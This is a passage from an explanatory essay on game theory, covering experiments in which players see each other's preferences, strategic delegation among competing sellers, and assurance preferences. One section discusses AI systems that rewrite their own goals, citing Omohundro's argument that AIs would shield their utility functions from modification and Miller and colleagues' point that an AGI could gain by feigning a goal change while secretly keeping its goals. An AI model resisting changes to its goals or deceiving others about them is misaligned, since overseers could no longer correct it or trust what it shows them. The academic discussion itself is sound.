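Students who knew that others would see their rankings might have misreported them, but they had little opportunity to do so usefully because they did not yet know which games they would play. If they had misreported, they should have chosen more actions that were dominated according to their stated rankings. They chose such actions in 26% of the cases where it was possible, compared with 24% for students whose rankings stayed private. These rates also limit what disclosure can achieve, since a student who can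 see that Up is dominant for Row still cannot be sure that Row will choose it.

### Revealing how people respond to contributions

An earlier paper, Wolff's *When best-replies are not in equilibrium*, reports experiments from 2012 and 2013 with a public good. Three players each have €20 and decide how much to contribute, in steps of €4. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.5 and divides it equally, so each euro contributed returns 50 cents to every player, including the contributor. Someone who cares only about their own earnings contributes nothing, although each player would end up with €30 instead of €20 if all three contributed everything.

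To measure preferences, Wolff first used a version of the game in which one player moves last and can see what the other two have contributed. Each participant stated what they would contribute in that position for each of the 21 possible combinations of the others' contributions. About 60% were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more, and 23% gave little or nothing whatever the others did. Wolff treated these answers as the participants' best responses, so contributions are in equilibrium if each player gives what they said they would give in response to the other two. Three people who always match the average of the others are in equilibrium whenever they all contribute the same amount. If someone who never contributes replaces one of them, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

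Participants then joined new groups and made their contributions at the same time. The 48 participants in the comparison group knew nothing about their partners. Another 188 saw both partners' complete schedules, and 92 of these could also click a button to list the equilibria. Afterwards, everyone could guess up to four times which pair of contributions their partners had made.

Among the informed participants, about 80% chose a best response to at least one of their guesses, 75% chose a contribution that belonged to some equilibrium, and 70% included an equilibrium among their guesses. But only about a third included their partners' actual contributions among their guesses. Just 6 of 60 groups were in equilibrium, which by Wolff's definition also requires correct beliefs. In all six, the only equilibrium was for nobody to contribute.

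The 75% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because some groups had several equilibria that together covered most of the possible contributions. In those groups, 80% of participants chose an equilibrium contribution, but randomly reassigning everyone's contributions would have produced 74%. The result is clearer in groups where contributing nothing was the only equilibrium. There, 72% chose it, compared with 54% by chance.

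Difficulty with the arithmetic does not seem to explain the wrong guesses, since the button that listed the equilibria made no noticeable difference. In a simpler version with two players and six possible contributions, 40% of participants still failed to name their partner's contribution in up to four guesses. Many participants seem to have doubted that people would act on their schedules. In the three-player groups, about a third expected contributions even from partners whose schedules showed they would give almost nothing.

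Wolff's 2025 paper gives more support to equilibrium predictions. Its 152 participants played in pairs with €15 each and saw their partner's schedule. They contributed exactly the equilibrium amount 51% of the time (taking the equilibrium with the highest contributions if there were several). Predicting that everyone would contribute nothing was right 41% of the time, and a random guess among the six options would be right 17% of the time.

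Wolff also asked for each participant's schedule three times, to see whether it was stable, and asked how likely other people were to repeat their earlier answers. About 56% of participants gave this a probability of at least 80%, and can be said to have trusted the schedules. Equilibrium predicted their behaviour better:

| | Own schedule unstable | Own schedule stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not trust others' schedules** | 36% | 45% |
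| **Trusted others' schedules** | 53% | 65% |

This suggests that showing people a preference is not enough for them to know it in the sense game theory assumes. But people who trust the schedules may also differ in other ways, and Wolff thinks they probably do, so the comparison is not a clean test.

The two papers reach different conclusions largely because they set different standards. The earlier one tests whether all members of a group choose and predict correctly, while the later one tests whether one person's contribution matches the prediction. If each member of a pair independently matches it 51% of the time, both will do so only about a quarter of the time. The later paper also compares equilibrium with rival theories rather than with perfect accuracy. Equilibria calculated from measured schedules predicted the spread of contributions in six older experiments fairly well, even though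 those participants had no information about each other's preferences. *Nash equilibrium play in preference games* (Rau, 2021), which partly uses the Heidelberg data, similarly found that equilibria based on measured preferences predict play better than equilibria based on money. Equilibrium therefore appears to fail in the laboratory partly because researchers use the wrong utilities, and not only because players don't know each other's.

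### Choosing against one's own preferences

Even correct knowledge of someone's measured utilities may not be enough to predict what they will do. Healy's Prisoner's Dilemma paid each player $10 if both cooperated and $5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $15 and the other player got $1. Of 144 participants, 45 cooperated. For 24 of them, cooperating was the best choice given the utilities they had reported and what they expected the other player to do. The other 21 chose against their own stated preferences and beliefs, including 18 whose reported utilities made defecting better whatever the other player did. In total, 97 participants reported utilities of this kind. Someone who could see those utilities would have predicted that all 97 would defect, and would have been wrong about 18.

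These participants may have made mistakes, but they were probably not just careless, since all 75 row players in another of Healy's games chose the best action according to their own utilities and beliefs. Healy thinks the 18 valued cooperating for its own sake, not only for the payments it led to. If so, their measured utilities were incomplete. Wolff's schedules avoid part of this problem because they record how people respond to what others do, including any wish to return a favour.

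People also hesitate to rely on their own predictions. In the game just mentioned, Right paid Column $15 if Row made the obvious choice and $1 otherwise, while Left paid $5 or $10. All 67 selfish column players were confident enough in Row for Right to be their best choice, yet 14 chose Left. When other participants played a version in which Column saw Row's move first, 28 of 30 chose Right. Learning a partner's preferences doesn't remove this kind of doubt, because the partner's move is still unknown.

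### More equilibrium play can mean less cooperation

In Game 3 of the Heidelberg experiment, suppose Column would have chosen Right but switches to Left after seeing that Row is selfish. Column's payment rises from €3 to €4, and Row's falls from €8 to €4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a student who would cooperate with a cooperator does better by defecting after learning that the opponent is selfish. The rise in equilibrium play that Brunner and colleagues found could therefore have come with a fall in cooperation, though their working paper does not report cooperation rates for the two treatments.

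Wolff's early experiments give more direct evidence. In groups where the only equilibrium was for nobody to contribute, 56% of uninformed participants contributed nothing, compared with 72% of those who saw their partners' schedules. In these groups, information brought people closer to equilibrium by making them less generous. Average contributions across all groups are harder to interpret because chance had put more uncooperative combinations of people into some treatments than others. Contributions averaged 30% of the endowment without information, 31% with the schedules, and 22% with the schedules and the button, but contributing nothing was the only equilibrium in 75%, 44% and 69% of the groups respectively.

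Cooperators can benefit from seeing one another's preferences. In Wolff's three-player groups, the partners of a conditional cooperator contributed €5.60 more in total than the partners of someone who gave almost nothing. But even when high contributions are an equilibrium, people may not all aim for them. Among the 50 participants in Wolff's later experiment who faced more than one equilibrium, 36% chose the contribution from the most generous equilibrium, 26% chose one from the least generous or an average equilibrium, and 36% chose a contribution that fitted none of them.

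As in Hume's story of the two farmers, people sometimes cooperate because they do not know who they are facing. Healy had pairs take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. In one version, the first player could stop at once and get $12, leaving the other $9. Each pass cost the player $1 if the opponent then stopped, but added $5 to the total. Two selfish players who knew each other's preferences, and trusted each other to reason backwards from the last move, would stop immediately. In the final round, no pair stopped in the first three turns, and most often they passed until the last turn, where stopping gave the players $21 and $25. Many participants were altruistic enough to prefer passing, and selfish participants passed early because they correctly expected to meet such people. Healy did not test disclosure here, but revealing that both players were selfish would have removed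 this reason to pass.

Selfish people also had a reason to pose as conditional cooperators, because the extra €5.60 was worth €2.80 to the person whose schedule prompted it. Wolff designed the experiments to discourage this by paying for only one randomly chosen part and by not telling participants in advance which answers others might see. Wolff estimated that faking had an expected gain of 37 cents and an expected cost of 40 cents, even for someone who knew which answers to fake.

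## Can an agent gain an advantage by changing its preferences where others can see?

Selfish players in Wolff's experiments could gain by pretending to be conditional cooperators, as long as nobody found out. Agents with visible utility functions cannot pretend in this way, but they may be able to change their preferences. An agent that does so will sometimes act against its original preferences, which makes it worse off by its original utility function. It can still gain overall by that function, because other agents respond to the preferences they see.

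The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the value of such commitments in 1960. Economists have since studied them mostly in firms, where owners can hire managers whose aims differ from their own. Economists call this strategic delegation. The result is a preference-choice game, with the two stages described earlier, whether an agent changes its own preferences or sends a representative.

### A seller that wants to sell more

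Two sellers offer the same product and have no costs. Each decides how much to bring to market without seeing what the other brings. Every unit then sells at a price of 12 − *q*1 − *q*2, where *q*1 and *q*2 are the two quantities. Seller 1 earns *q*1(12 − *q*1 − *q*2), which is highest when *q*1 = (12 − *q*2)/2. Likewise, Seller 2's best quantity is (12 − *q*1)/2. Both conditions hold only when each sells 4. The price is then 4, and each earns 16.

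Now suppose Seller 1 visibly comes to value each unit it sells at an extra 3, on top of the price. Its adopted utility function is *q*1(12 − *q*1 − *q*2) + 3*q*1, so its best quantity rises to (15 − *q*2)/2. Seller 2's preferences don't change. Each seller's quantity is now the best response to the other's when Seller 1 sells 6 and Seller 2 sells 3. The price falls to 3, so Seller 1 earns 18 and Seller 2 earns 9. Seller 1 earns 2 more than when it cared only about profit.

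Seller 1 gains only because Seller 2 sells less. If Seller 2 had kept selling 4 units, the price would have been 2, and Seller 1 would have earned only 12 from its 6 units. But Seller 2 can see that Seller 1 is now keen to sell, so it expects a low price and cuts back.

Seller 1 could not have achieved this by keeping its original preferences and announcing that it would sell 6. If Seller 2 believed the announcement and sold 3, Seller 1 would do better by selling 4.5 and earning 20.25. Seller 2 can work this out, so it would not believe the announcement. With the adopted utility function, 6 is Seller 1's best response to 3. Economists call an agent that can move first and let the others respond a Stackelberg leader. The most Seller 1 could earn in that position is also 18, so its visible preferences give it the benefit of moving first even though both sellers choose at the same time.

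In *Micro-microfoundations*, Lecouteux (2017) uses the Greek debt crisis of 2015 to explain the difference between a bluff and a commitment of this kind. In a simplified version, Greece chooses whether to accept austerity, and Brussels chooses whether to provide aid. Either action would prevent a default, but each side would rather the other acted.

| | Brussels gives aid | Brussels refuses |
|---|---|---|
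| **Greece accepts austerity** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Greece refuses austerity** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Brussels refuses aid, Greece does better by accepting austerity, so a Greek threat to default would be a bluff. But the Greek finance minister, Yanis Varoufakis, wrote in the *New York Times* that his government would do what was right and was not playing a bargaining game. If the government really preferred default to breaking its election promise, refusing austerity would be its best choice whatever Brussels did, and Brussels would do best to pay. Lecouteux thinks Varoufakis probably meant it. But a representative's preferences commit a government only while the representative is in charge, and Greece adopted an austerity plan after Varoufakis resigned.

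### When both sellers change their preferences

If one seller can gain by changing its preferences, so can the other. Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied this in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, using two firms, each with an owner who cares only about profit and a manager who makes the decisions. The owners set their managers' pay at the same time, and then the managers see both contracts and compete. Pay depends on a mixture of profit and sales revenue, which leads managers to treat each unit as costing less than it does. The running example has no costs, so profit equals revenue, and a bonus for each unit sold has to replace the mixture.

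Suppose the two managers get bonuses of *b*1 and *b*2 per unit. Solving their two conditions together gives *q*1 = (12 + 2*b*1 − *b*2)/3 and a price of (12 − *b*1 − *b*2)/3. Owner 1's profit is the product of these, and it is highest when *b*1 = (12 − *b*2)/4. If the other owner pays no bonus, the best bonus is therefore 3, as above. If both owners choose optimally, each pays 2.4. Each firm then sells 4.8 at a price of 2.4 and earns 11.52, well below the 16 that each would earn if neither paid a bonus. (The bonuses do not count as a cost to the owners, because they can lower the manager's basic salary to match.)

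This table shows the owners' profits if each must choose between no bonus and a bonus of 2.4.

| | Owner 2: no bonus | Owner 2: bonus of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1: no bonus** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Owner 1: bonus of 2.4** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma over which preferences to give their managers. If each firm instead sold 3, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18. Both owners can see this, but either would gain by making its manager more aggressive. This competition benefits their customers by lowering the price from 4 to 2.4. Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation makes firms that choose quantities compete harder.

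An owner could protect itself from an aggressive rival by ordering its manager to sell exactly 4 units, whatever the rival's manager wants. The other owner would then gain nothing from a bonus, because the best response to a fixed 4 is also 4. If owners can give such orders, both ordering 4 is another equilibrium, in which each earns 16. Fershtman and Judd concede that this would be the more natural outcome if the owners knew demand in advance. But if they don't, a fixed order prevents the manager from selling more when demand is high and less when it is low. A manager who is free to adjust to demand will also adjust to an aggressive rival by selling less.

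### Competing on price

Visible preferences can also help both sides. Suppose the two sellers offer different products and choose prices. Seller 1 sells 12 − 2*p*1 + *p*2 units, and Seller 2 sells 12 − 2*p*2 + *p*1, so each sells less when it raises its own price and more when the other does. Costs are still zero. Each seller's best price is one quarter of the sum of 12 and the other's price. In equilibrium, both charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32.

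Now suppose each seller adopts a visible distaste for selling, as if every unit cost it an amount *s*. Seller 2's best price is then (12 + 2*s* + *p*1)/4. If Seller 1 takes this response into account when choosing its own preferences, Seller 1's profit is *p*1(15 + *s*/2 − 1.75*p*1), which is highest at a price of (30 + *s*)/7. When both sellers have the same distaste *s*, they charge 4 + 2*s*/3. These two prices are equal when *s* is 6/11, or about 0.55. Each seller then charges about 4.36, sells 7.64 units and earns about 33.3.

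Either seller would gain even if it were the only one to change. If only Seller 1 changed, its best level of distaste would be about 0.54. It would then charge 4.29, and Seller 2 would raise its price by less, to 4.07. Seller 1's profit would rise to 32.14 and Seller 2's to 33.15, so the seller that kept its original preferences would gain more. When both change, each still earns less than the 36 it could earn if both charged 6.

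The two games differ in how one seller's choice affects the other's best choice. In the quantity game, when Seller 1 sells one more unit, Seller 2's best quantity falls by half a unit, so economists call the quantities strategic substitutes. In the price game, when Seller 1 raises its price by 1, Seller 2's best price rises by 0.25, so the prices are strategic complements. A seller wants its rival to sell less in the quantity game, which it achieves by being aggressive, and to charge more in the price game, which it achieves by being mild.

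The same sellers can be in either situation, depending on whether they choose prices or quantities. If the two sellers with different products chose quantities, each would sell 7.2 units at a price of 4.8 and earn 34.56. Suppose that before competing, each could choose how much to care about the other's profit. Sellers that choose prices would each add a third of the other's profit to their own, and sellers that choose quantities would each subtract a fifth of it. Both pairs would end up charging 4.5, selling 7.5 units and earning 33.75. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that the two kinds of competition lead to the same outcome when owners have enough power over their managers' incentives. Visible preferences raise profits from 32 when the sellers choose prices and lower them from 34.56 when they choose quantities, so whether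 they help depends on what the sellers would have earned without them.

### How general is the advantage?

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, considered biases such as altruism, overconfidence and concern for status, each of which can be strong or weak, positive or negative. (Negative altruism is spite.) They proved that in almost every game of the kind they studied, and for almost every such bias, some amount of the bias benefits an agent whose opponent has none.

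In the quantity game, a small bonus of 0.3 leads Seller 1 to sell 4.2 instead of 4, and Seller 2 cuts back to 3.9. If Seller 2 had stayed at 4, Seller 1 would have lost only 0.04, because profit changes very little near the best quantity, which was 4. Seller 2's response adds 0.42, so Seller 1's profit rises to 16.38. A bonus one-tenth as large would reduce the direct loss to about a hundredth of its size, but the gain from the response only to about a tenth. For small enough changes, the effect of the response therefore outweighs the direct loss, unless the response has no effect on the agent's payoff. If the response is harmful, the agent can adopt the opposite bias.

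This argument requires actions that agents can adjust by small amounts, and equilibria in which those actions are not at the limits of their range, so it does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Row added a tenth of Column's payoff to its own, cooperating with a cooperator would give it 3.3, but defecting would give it 4. Row would still defect, so Column would have no change in behavior to respond to. Row would need a larger change, such as adopting assurance preferences (to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector). The theorem also shows only that an agent can gain when its opponent is unbiased. When both agents change their preferences, both can lose, as in the quantity game.

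According to *Choosing one's preferences*, agents will make such commitments if some outcome that a first mover could achieve is not a Nash equilibrium. However, the preference-choice game always has at least one equilibrium in which the agents play a Nash equilibrium of the original game, as when both owners in the quantity game order their managers to sell 4.

Lecouteux studied which preferences agents would choose by letting each player decide how much weight to put on the others' payoffs. In symmetric games that meet some conditions limiting how strongly players affect one another, players choose positive weights when their actions are strategic complements and negative weights when they are strategic substitutes. The positive weights always add up to less than the weight a player puts on its own payoff, so cooperation is only partial. In the original quantity game, if only one seller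 could choose its preferences, it would choose to care only about the difference between the two profits. It would then sell 6 whatever its rival did, and earn 18. If both could choose, each would aim to maximize its own profit minus a third of the other's, and would earn 13.5.

Lecouteux applies this to climate negotiations. When one country cuts its emissions, further cuts by other countries become less urgent, so cuts are strategic substitutes. A government can therefore gain by visibly caring less about the problem, since the others will then do more. If all governments do this, total cuts fall. Lecouteux recommends treaties that turn cuts into complements, for example by setting common technology standards and imposing trade sanctions on countries that fall behind. The model has only two identical countries and assumes governments can commit to new preferences, so it is better evidence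 about the incentive than about any actual treaty.

The outcome also depends on which preferences agents can adopt. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) lets an agent change its preferences only by ceasing to distinguish between payoffs in some range, as a person might regard any salary above a certain level as good enough. With this restriction, strategic substitutes do not always lead to aggression. An agent that changes its preferences alone still treats the other worse than before, as in the earlier results, but if both agents depart from their ordinary best responses, each treats the other better.

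The quantity game has an equilibrium of the second kind. Suppose each seller regards all profits of 18 or more as equally good. If both sell 3, each earns 18 and has no reason to sell more. A seller also wouldn't gain by going back to its original preferences. If its rival still earned at least 18, the seller could earn at most 18, because their combined profit can't exceed 36. Otherwise, the rival would respond like an ordinary profit-maximiser, against which a seller can earn at most 18. Visible preferences can thus lead the same two sellers to earn either 11.52 each or 18 each. Even with these preferences, they aren't guaranteed to earn 18, because both selling 4 is still an equilibrium.

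### AI systems that change their goals

An AI system might be able to rewrite its own utility function and show others the result. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would try to protect their utility functions from modification. An AI built to make paperclips will judge a proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result, and a future self with a different goal would usually make fewer. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. A system might care about the form of its own utility function, or might need to free the memory the function takes up. It might also change the function to influence other agents, for example by adding a desire for revenge that would deter attackers.

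*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops this last exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. According to the paper, an AGI would usually change its utility function only if it expected to do better by its old function, cared how other agents would treat it, and knew that those agents could observe its utility function at least partly. An AGI far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treated it, so it would keep its goals.

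The quantity game shows why the third condition matters. If Seller 2 could not see Seller 1's bonus of 3, it would go on selling 4. Seller 1 would sell 5.5 and earn only 13.75, less than the 16 it earned before, because its new preference would lead it to sell more without leading Seller 2 to sell less. Miller and colleagues add that an AGI would do even better if it could convince others it had changed while secretly staying the same, so others would have good reason to doubt any apparent change.

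The same logic applies in some stranger cases. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents later could visibly adopt an intense dislike of green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, increasing the number of paperclips, which was its original goal.

Other changes can backfire. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that could not bear to receive less than $80 would probably get $80, but two such agents would get nothing. Even a visible commitment to honesty can hurt the agent that makes it. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong goes away, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 8 to the AGI. If everyone knows the AGI might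 lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and raids the fields, so the AGI gets 8. If everyone knows the AGI cannot lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so its silence would reveal that the castle is weak. The AGI then gets 10 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 5.

Another danger is that an AGI will judge its next change by its adopted utility function, not its original one. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each agreeing to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences. Both agree because, by their adopted utility functions, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximiser has made two voluntary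 changes, each of which looked good to it at the time, and now works against its original goal.

It could have protected itself by including a rule in the first change that forbade any later change that was bad for paperclips. But such a rule would give allies less reason to trust the agent, because its old goal would still have a special status.

### Would competing AIs end up with the same goals?

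Miller and colleagues use these arguments against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A smarter AGI would notice more opportunities to gain by changing its goals, so in some environments its goals would depend on its intelligence. They also suggest that many AGIs might converge on nearly the same utility function if they competed fiercely for scarce resources, slightly weaker competitors died, all had the same technology, and they could not agree to limit the competition. Each AGI would give increasing weight to influencing others and less to its original goal. They stress that convergence is only a possibility.

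Some economic theory supports them. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) found conditions under which a population converges on a single bias if more successful types become more common. Roughly, the game between any two types must have only one equilibrium, and repeatedly eliminating biases that always do worse than some other bias must leave only one bias. The quantity game meets these conditions. If sellers differ in how much they visibly overestimate the value of selling another unit, the population converges on an overestimate of 2.4, which is also the bonus that rational owners would choose.

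Increasing the number of sellers also gives some support to the idea that strategic goals crowd out original ones. The distortion in managers' incentives does shrink towards zero as the number of firms grows, as Fershtman and Judd proved. In the running example, the equilibrium bonus falls from 2.4 with two sellers to 1.07 with ten. But the price falls faster, to 0.12, so the bonus makes up nine-tenths of the value each of the ten managers places on selling a unit. Competition leaves each firm with a profit of only 0.14, compared with 1.19 if nobody used bonuses.

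However, the preferences that agents converge on depend on the game. Sellers do best with a taste for selling in the quantity game and a distaste for it in the price game. An AGI that played both would need preferences that varied with the situation. Miller and colleagues reply that one overall utility function might specify what to want in each environment. That is possible, but AGIs in different environments would still act on different goals, and might store only the part of the function they needed.

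A population may also settle on a mixture, as in Miller and colleagues' example of aggressive and passive AGIs. With the payoffs from the Greek example, an aggressive agent gets 3 when it meets a passive one, which gets 1. Two passive agents get 2 each, and two aggressive agents get nothing. If a fraction *x* of the population is aggressive, aggressive agents average 3(1 − *x*) and passive ones average 2 − *x*. The averages are equal when half the population is aggressive. Passive agents do better above that fraction and aggressive ones do better below it, so neither type takes over, even under strong competition.

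Original goals might also survive in a reduced form. AGIs that formed alliances by adopting parts of each other's goals would each put less weight on their own goal, but their allies would give it some weight. A former paperclip maximiser might have written a rule into its utility function that allows only changes expected to produce more paperclips. Miller and colleagues accept both points, but if their four conditions held exactly, an AGI whose rule blocked a useful change would lose to one without such a rule. They also doubt the condition that AGIs could not coordinate. The AGIs would all benefit from a limit on how much of their original goals they gave up, and visible utility functions would make violations easier to detect, although an AGI might still reveal a change only to the neighbour it wanted to influence.

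Even if the AGIs' utility functions converged completely, they might not want the same outcomes. The two managers with bonuses of 2.4 have utility functions of the same form, but each wants its own firm to sell more and the other to sell less. AGIs that all cared mainly about their own survival would be in the same position. Miller and colleagues point out that convergence would make cooperation easier if the shared function gave the AGIs a common aim, such as making paperclips, and harder if it made them compete for the same resources.

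## How can agents adopt preferences that make cooperation stable?

A large enough change in preferences can make an agent cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a selfish partner can exploit an agent that cooperates with anyone. To avoid this, an agent needs preferences that depend on what its partner does or wants.

### Altruism

Suppose Row becomes altruistic by adopting a utility function equal to its original utility plus *a* times Column's. In the running game, cooperating costs Row 1 whatever Column does, since Row gets 3 instead of 4, or 0 instead of 1. It also gives Column 3 more, since Column gets 3 instead of 0, or 4 instead of 1. Row therefore cooperates if 3*a* is greater than 1, that is, if *a* is greater than 1/3. (On the scale that multiplies Column's utilities by 100, the threshold would be 1/300.)

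If both agents adopt a weight above 1/3, both cooperate and each gets 3 by its original utility function. But a selfish Column can see that Row will cooperate regardless, so it defects, gets 4 and leaves Row with 0. If each agent must choose between altruism and selfishness, the payoffs match those of the running game, with altruism in place of cooperating and selfishness in place of defecting. Selfishness is dominant, so the agents face the same dilemma when they choose their preferences.

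With other payoffs, an altruist may treat cooperators and defectors differently. Suppose a lone defector got 5 instead of 4. Cooperating with a cooperator would then lower Row's payoff by 2 and raise Column's by 3, so Row would do it only if *a* was above 2/3. Cooperating with a defector would lower Row's payoff by 1 and raise Column's by 4, so a weight above 1/4 would be enough. With a weight of 1/2, Row would cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators. If a lone defector got 3.5, the thresholds would be 1/6 for a cooperator and 2/5 for a defector. With a weight of 0.3, Row would then cooperate only with cooperators, which would protect it from exploitation.

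### Assurance preferences

An agent can also adopt this last pattern directly, whatever the payoffs, by taking on assurance preferences, which the economist Amartya Sen described in 1974 and which also rank mutual cooperation first. In the running game, Row and Column can acquire them by lowering the utility of defecting alone from 4 to 2, as Row did in an earlier example. An agent that dislikes coming out ahead might, for example, subtract half of its lead over the other from its own payoff. Its utility from defecting alone would then be 4 − 2 = 2, and its other three utilities would stay the same.

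| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now does best by doing what the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each agent cooperates with probability 1/2. If Column cooperates with probability *q*, Row expects 3*q* from cooperating and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from defecting. These are equal when *q* is 1/2, and the same holds for Column, so neither agent can gain by changing. In this equilibrium, all four outcomes are equally likely, and each agent gets 2 on average by its original utility function.

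*A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations* (Raub, 1990) studies agents who deliberately choose such preferences. The next table groups the results by the agents' original utility functions, assuming that two agents with assurance preferences will cooperate.

| | Column adopts assurance preferences | Column keeps its original preferences |
|---|---|---|
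| **Row adopts assurance preferences** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Row keeps its original preferences** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If Column has assurance preferences, Row gets 3 by adopting them too. If Row kept its original preferences, Column would see that Row was going to defect and would defect as well. Both agents adopting assurance preferences is therefore an equilibrium. Neither adopting them is also an equilibrium, since one agent cannot start cooperation alone. But in this table, adopting them never does worse than keeping the original preferences. Against a selfish Column, Row sees that Column will defect, so it defects too and gets 1, the same as it would have got with its original preferences. Row would do better by staying selfish only against an unconditional altruist, because it could then get 4.

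Row avoids exploitation only because it can see what Column wants. If Row wrongly believed that Column had assurance preferences, it might cooperate alone and get 0.

Even when both agents have assurance preferences and can see this, they have to settle on mutual cooperation. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, consider it reasonable to expect that they will, because mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. But Row should cooperate only if it is more than 50% confident that Column will, whereas in Hi-Lo a confidence of 1/11 was enough. Defecting also guarantees Row at least 1, while cooperating may leave it with 0. In Hi-Lo, neither action was safe. Similarly, according to *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, people who like to return favours or dislike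 inequality want to match their partner, so their preferences are compatible with any level of cooperation, including none.

Row can make cooperation easier to reach by adopting a stronger dislike of exploiting a cooperator. If its adopted utility for defecting alone is *t*, Row cooperates when its confidence that Column will cooperate exceeds 1/(4 − *t*). Lowering *t* from 2 to 0 reduces the required confidence from 1/2 to 1/4. This change also makes Row's promises to cooperate more believable. When *t* is 2, Row would want Column to cooperate even if Row planned to defect, because it would then get 2 instead of 1. When *t* is 0, a Row that planned to defect would get 0 if Column cooperated and 1 if Column defected, so it would have no reason to promise cooperation falsely.

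However, an agent that needs little assurance is easier to exploit. Suppose Column adopts preferences that make it indifferent between its two actions, and the agents settle on an equilibrium in which Column cooperates just over a quarter of the time. A Row with a *t* of 0 will still cooperate. By their original functions, Column then averages almost 3.75 and Row little more than 0.75, which is less than Row would get from mutual defection. Against a Row with a *t* of 2, Column would have to cooperate more than half the time and would average at most 3.5. Against a Row with a *t* of 2.9, Column could get only about 3.09, barely more than the 3 it gets from always cooperating, but Row would need to be 91% confident of Column's cooperation before cooperating itself.

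Raub's general theorem covers any number of agents. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, everyone adopting a generalised form of assurance preferences is an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain more than a small amount, ε, by choosing other preferences.

Oesterheld and Conitzer regard Raub's paper as very early work on program equilibrium, with "utility functions as a programming language". An agent that could submit a program might write "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". In Raub's game, an agent can submit only a utility function, which contains no such condition. Assurance preferences produce similar behaviour indirectly, because an agent that maximises them will cooperate if the other agent does. But unlike two copies of the program, which always cooperate, two agents with assurance preferences may still both defect.

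### Responding to kindness

People who return favours seem to care more about those who treat them well. Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, turned this idea into axioms for two-player games. In their model, a player judges its strategies by its own payoff plus a weight times the opponent's payoff, as an altruist would, but the weight depends on the opponent's strategy.

Two main assumptions lead to this weighted sum. The first is that, for any given strategy of the opponent, the player's preferences among its own strategies satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. The second is that if two of its strategies are equally good for the opponent, the player prefers the one that is better for itself. The formula then follows from a theorem Harsanyi proved about social welfare. Segal and Sobel add an axiom that a player becomes more willing to benefit its opponent when the opponent switches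 to a nicer strategy, all else equal. With some technical conditions, they prove that the weight is higher exactly when the opponent's strategy is nicer.

They suggest measuring how nice a strategy is by either the highest or the lowest payoff it allows the other player. In the running game, Row gets 3 or 4 if Column cooperates and 0 or 1 if Column defects, so cooperating is nicer by either measure. Suppose Row puts a weight of 1/2 on a cooperator's payoff and no weight on a defector's. Row will cooperate with a cooperator, since 3 + 1.5 is more than 4, and defect against a defector, since 1 is more than 0. Any weight above 1/3 for cooperators and below 1/3 for defectors has the same effect. Two such players again have both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria, because each prefers to cooperate only if the other does.

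Judging an agent by its strategy can also miss its motives. One of Segal and Sobel's examples adds a third strategy for Column to the running game. Like cooperating, it gives Row a payoff of 3 or 4, but it gives Column 2 more than cooperating would. A Column that cooperates gives up those 2, so Row might well consider cooperating nicer than the third strategy. In Segal and Sobel's theorem, niceness depends only on what Row can get, so the theorem leaves out such judgements.

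Alternatively, an agent can respond to what its partner is like. The economist David Levine proposed preferences of this kind in 1998 to explain behaviour in experiments. Each agent has a fixed level of altruism, *a*R for Row and *a*C for Column, but also cares more about altruistic agents than about selfish or spiteful ones. Row's weight on Column's payoff is

(*a*R + λ*a*C) / (1 + λ),

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much Column's altruism matters to Row. Column's weight on Row's payoff follows the same formula with the agents reversed.

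People in experiments can only guess at each other's altruism, but suppose that Row and Column can see it and that λ is 1. Each agent's weight on the other's payoff is then the average of their two levels of altruism. If both have a level of 1/2, both weights are 1/2, which is above 1/3, so each cooperates whatever it expects the other to do. If one has a level of 1/2 and the other has a level of 0, both weights are 1/4 and both defect. These results match the table for assurance preferences, except that mutual cooperation is now the only equilibrium between two altruists, because each responds to a trait it has already seen rather than an action it has to predict.

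This works well only if agents respond strongly enough to each other's altruism. If λ is 1/2, an agent with an altruism level of 1/2 puts a weight of about 0.37 on the payoff of a partner with a level of 0.1, and so cooperates. The partner puts a weight of only about 0.23 on the first agent's payoff, so it defects and gets a payoff of 4. An agent that can choose its own visible altruism could therefore gain by adopting just enough to get the other to cooperate, but not enough to cooperate itself.

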